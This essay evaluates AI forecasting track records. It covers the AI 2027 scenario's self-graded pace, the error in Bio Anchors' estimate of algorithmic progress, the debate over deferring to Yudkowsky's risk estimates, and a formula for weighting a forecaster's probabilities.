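*AI 2027* lets readers check whether Kokotajlo's success continued. This time he wrote with Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, so its correct and incorrect predictions are partly theirs.

The group graded its own numerical predictions by converting each one into a pace. The pace was 1 if something happened exactly when the scenario predicted, and 0.5 if it took twice as long. For example, the scenario predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, a pace of roughly a third. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. The average pace across the different kinds of measure in 2025 was about 0.65.

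Forecasters can also use a pace to revise the dates. The scenario's rapid takeoff, in which AI automates coding and then becomes far more capable than people, spans 2027. January 2027 is 21 months after publication. At 0.65 times the predicted speed, those 21 months become about 32, so the takeoff would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so it shifted the period again, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Such revisions make sense only if the scenario has the right events in the right order. If some later step is much harder than the authors think, the delay will not be proportional.

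Some of the individual measures depend heavily on the authors' choices. One is the length of coding tasks that AI can complete four times out of five. Against the curve the authors published in April 2025, progress ran at 0.66 times the predicted pace. But that curve contained an error, and against a trajectory that their model actually produced, the figure was 1.04. A reader could therefore describe the same result as a third slower than predicted or about on schedule. The authors disclosed both figures and suggested that a forecast from their newer model would have fallen between them.

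The most disputed measure is how much AI speeds up AI research itself, which the authors call uplift. An uplift of 1.9 means that a company makes progress on its software 1.9 times as fast as it would without AI, and the scenario reaches that level at the end of 2026. Uplift has to be estimated, and the authors later decided that the estimate they made at publication was too high for early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old one for the start of the scenario, so uplift was well behind the scenario's pace.

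This mixes up an error in the starting estimate with an error in the predicted growth. Suppose, with invented figures, that the authors had put uplift at 1.1 at the start and predicted 1.3 by the end of the year. They later decide that it began at 1.0 and ended at 1.1. Uplift then made no progress from their original starting point, but half the predicted gain from the corrected one. The first comparison shows how far uplift was behind the forecast, while the second shows how fast it was growing, which is more relevant to later dates. If better evidence raised the estimate for the end of 2025, the overall pace would rise with it.

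The evidence on uplift is mixed. METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source programmers and found that they took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Anthropic later surveyed its own technical staff, whose median estimate was that AI made them twice as fast at coding. People can misjudge their own speed, so the survey deserves less trust than its large effect suggests, but it covered newer tools and different work. Faster coding also doesn't speed up research by the same amount. If coding takes 40 per cent of a project's time and becomes twice as fast, the project takes 80 per cent as long, an uplift of only 1.25.

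Self-grading matters most for the verbal predictions, the majority of which the authors considered on pace. They did admit some errors, such as predicting that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals when the real lead was more like zero to two. But a reader of the grading asked which company was supposed to be leading, since different companies were ahead in different areas, and gave another prediction a B because it used the word "frequently" without specifying how often. An outside grader would probably have been somewhat stricter. The numerical results are more trustworthy because the authors published them in a spreadsheet that anyone can check.

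The survey records what informed people expected at about the same time as *AI 2027*, a comparison that was missing for the 2021 essay. Both the survey and *AI 2027* were too optimistic about software repair. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025, when the best was 74.5. It underestimated the leading company's revenue by about 10 per cent, while the survey underestimated the combined revenue of three companies by nearly half. The two revenue questions were not identical, and the *AI 2027* team had more recent information because the scenario appeared a few months later. Even so, the revenue results are modest evidence that the team knew more than its peers about the business of AI, though nothing here shows that it knew more about test scores.

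The results for 2026 have so far followed a similar pattern. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* that OpenAI was already well past that revenue figure. According to a Reuters report that month, *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*, the company was seeking a valuation little more than half the one in the scenario.

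The coding measure may be impossible to grade. To be on pace, AI would have to complete tasks that take people about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. But METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May 2026, that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The AI Futures Project had guessed that nobody could be highly confident by the end of 2026 whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. So far, events have mostly tested the scenario's opening chapters, which describe faster versions of familiar products. The claim that made the scenario famous, that AI will greatly accelerate its own development, appears in later chapters.

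### How one bad estimate spoiled Bio Anchors

A forecaster can reason well about most of a problem and still get the answer badly wrong. Cotra's 2020 report, Bio Anchors, estimated when AI might match human abilities. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, basing her guesses on biology, such as the computation done by a human brain. She then estimated how fast the computation available to developers was growing and calculated when it would reach the amount needed. Her central estimate was in the 2050s.

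Alexander reviewed the report six years later in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found much of it impressive. Cotra had correctly expected progress to come from increasing computing power, and her estimates of how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper were close. But she had estimated that better algorithms would make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year. The real figure was about 200 per cent, according to Epoch AI research that John Crox used in a 2025 assessment.

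Developers benefit from more computation and from using it better, so the two rates multiply. Their product is the growth in "effective compute". Cotra, and Tom Davidson, who later extended her model, expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, and the observed figure was 10.7. Alexander puts the distance to be covered at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. Assuming constant growth, the time needed is 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth):

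| Estimates used | Yearly growth | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's and Davidson's | 3.6 | 22 |
| The same, with algorithms improving 68 per cent a year | 4.7 | 18 |
| The same, with algorithms improving 200 per cent a year | 8.3 | 13 |
| All observed rates | 10.7 | 12 |

Correcting only the rate for algorithms removes nine of the ten years' difference. The real model was more complicated, but Crox got a similar result, a date of 2030, when he put the observed rates into Davidson's version.

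The second row uses the rate from Cotra's main source, a paper by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress because she thought researchers would find it harder to improve something nobody had built yet. Progress was in fact faster than the paper's rate, and using that rate would have closed less than half the gap. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster at the frontier of AI than on old, easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the simple improvements.

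Cotra had warned readers that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had researched least. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed at the time that her seemingly elaborate calculation rested on a few rough guesses, including one about algorithmic progress. AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn objected that the model used single values for important quantities instead of ranges. With ranges, Cotra would probably have given more weight to early dates. Her model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

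*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that multiplying rough guesses works only when each guess is roughly right, and rejects the idea that one bad number was the problem. If five guesses are each off by about a factor of two, in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the answer is off by less than a factor of five. If one guess has no connection to reality, neither does the answer. The post's main example is Cotra's upper estimate, based on all the computation done by animals during evolution, more than 90 per cent of which came from nematode worms. Alexander had replied to such complaints that the extreme estimates cancelled out and that the most plausible one, used alone, gave almost the same date. The post answers that anyone who included the estimate based on worms should not be trusted to make the other estimates.

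That goes too far, because the rest can be checked separately, and much of it held up. But the post is right that the estimate of the computation needed, though plausible, can't be verified until someone has built the system. For the same reason, the post is premature in saying that Cotra was wrong and Yudkowsky, who had criticised her report, was right. Her forecast for the 2050s looks bad because most forecasts are now earlier, and the corrected model's date of 2030 is itself a forecast. Her estimate of algorithmic progress, however, has already proved wrong.

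Yudkowsky's criticism is also hard to score. He expected shorter timelines, partly because he thought people would discover a new approach that made Cotra's calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten credits him for the shorter timelines but says that no such approach has appeared. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that letting models think for longer before answering was this kind of change, which a commenter disputes. Both readings are defensible because Yudkowsky had not specified how large a change would count.

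The great advantage of Cotra's report for judging future forecasts is that others could find the faulty part and replace it. If someone had said in 2020, without giving reasons, that human-level AI would arrive in 2030, that date may look better today, but a reader wouldn't know what to adjust when conditions change. Kokotajlo used Cotra's approach with his own estimate of the computation required, and in 2021 his median date was about 2029. Before trusting either of them again, a reader should check which inputs the next forecast shares with the last one. Cotra's third place in the 2025 survey also suggests that a forecaster can do poorly over thirty years and still make excellent forecasts over twelve months.

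### Pioneers and their probabilities

Yudkowsky's case raises the opposite problem, because many people trust him for ideas that later became influential. In 2022 he began saying publicly that advanced AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022) argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

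Garfinkel's clearest examples are two old predictions that failed. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) would arrive by 2010, and he thought human extinction would follow by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. The team planned a new programming language for the project. Garfinkel adds more disputable cases, including arguments for AI risk that Yudkowsky treated as nearly decisive and that other researchers later found to have large gaps.

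Garfinkel deliberately picked examples that reflect badly on Yudkowsky, so they can't show how often Yudkowsky is wrong. Garfinkel also acknowledged that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he wrote about nanotechnology. The examples are still relevant because they resemble the current forecast. In each, Yudkowsky was highly confident that a new technology would have dramatic results. Mistakes about elections or share prices would be much less informative.

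Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected strongly in the discussion of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, writing that for people who break new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that researchers with cleaner records often have them because they never made large claims. He also suspected hindsight bias, since people who now find the arguments for AI risk familiar can hardly imagine how badly they would have done at inventing them. The effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as they can, had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and Ngo thought this was better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list.

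Garfinkel distinguished whether Yudkowsky is an unusually original thinker, which Garfinkel did not deny, from whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. This distinction seems right to me, and it weakens Ngo's reply more than he allowed. Original thinkers will be wrong more often than people who repeat the consensus, but they need not be overconfident. Someone with ten bold ideas can give each a 20 per cent chance, see eight fail, and still be perfectly calibrated. The effective altruism community's move towards Yudkowsky's views suggests that his ideas were worth attention, but it does not show that the probability of disaster is 99 per cent. Garfinkel also took the risk seriously, but put it at only a few per cent this century.

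Ngo then questioned how much the exact probabilities matter. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, and suggested correcting for it and then giving the corrected view substantial weight. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90 per cent sure of the ideas behind a research project, and other experts think they have a 10 per cent chance of being right. Halve his figure to 45 per cent and give it 30 per cent of the weight:

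*0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%*

This roughly doubles the estimated chance that the project is worthwhile. Ngo thought a factor of two would rarely change a funding decision in such an uncertain field.

Another researcher, Rohin Shah, replied that the factor is often much larger. If AI has a 99.99 per cent chance of killing everyone, then work to prevent other extinction risks, such as an engineered pandemic, matters in only one case in 10,000, compared with more than half of cases if the chance is below 50 per cent. Ngo answered that Shah was using one of Yudkowsky's opinions and ignoring related ones, such as his belief that money could do little to reduce the danger from AI. That is a fair warning against taking single numbers out of a worldview, but we still need to know whether the number is roughly right.

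Ngo's correction is also harder to apply than it sounds. Halving a probability of 99 per cent gives about 50 per cent. But one could equally assume that Yudkowsky overstates the strength of his evidence by a factor of two, and correct for this by taking the square root of the odds, which turns 99 to 1 into about 10 to 1, or 91 per cent. Deciding which correction fits him better would require a large set of his scored forecasts, which doesn't exist. His originality is a reason to study his arguments carefully, but readers have little basis for adjusting his probability by any particular amount.

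### Weighting the next forecast

A reader who trusts a forecaster partly can combine the forecaster's probability with her own:

*new estimate = t × forecaster's probability + (1 − t) × own probability*

Here *t* is the chance that the forecaster is skilled, multiplied by the chance that the skill applies to the new question. We estimate the first chance from the track record. The second depends on how closely the new forecast resembles the old ones in subject, horizon, method and conditions.

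Accuracy in one subject often doesn't carry over to a neighbouring one. Kokotajlo predicted AI products much more accurately than politics, and the survey's respondents predicted test results more accurately than revenue. The tournament evidence covers only months, and nobody has measured how quickly skill fades over the following years, so a track record should count for substantially less when a forecast looks several years ahead. A reader can compare the methods behind old and new forecasts by listing the inputs that most affect the answer and checking which of them the forecaster has estimated successfully before. The old record should add no confidence in the estimate of a new input, such as the rate of algorithmic progress in Bio Anchors.

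A forecaster's accuracy can rise or fall as conditions change. She may improve after joining a good team. If she noticed a trend early, she loses that advantage once everyone is watching it. And if AI starts to speed up its own development, trends measured before then may no longer help her predict what comes next.

Suppose the record gives a forecaster a 30 per cent chance of being skilled. She gives some event a 50 per cent chance and the reader gives it 10 per cent. The second column below is a judgement, and another reader might well choose different values:

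| Subject of the new forecast | Chance that her skill applies | *t* | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products next year, with familiar methods | 80% | 0.24 | 20% |
| Automated AI research in three years | 30% | 0.09 | 14% |
| Political reaction to AI, after a record on products | 10% | 0.03 | 11% |

The formula gives no weight to an unskilled forecaster's opinion, which slightly undervalues it if the forecaster is well informed. It also assumes that the reader formed her own estimate without relying on the forecaster. If she moved from 5 per cent to 10 per cent after reading the forecaster's arguments, she should use a smaller *t*, because her estimate already reflects some of the forecaster's skill.
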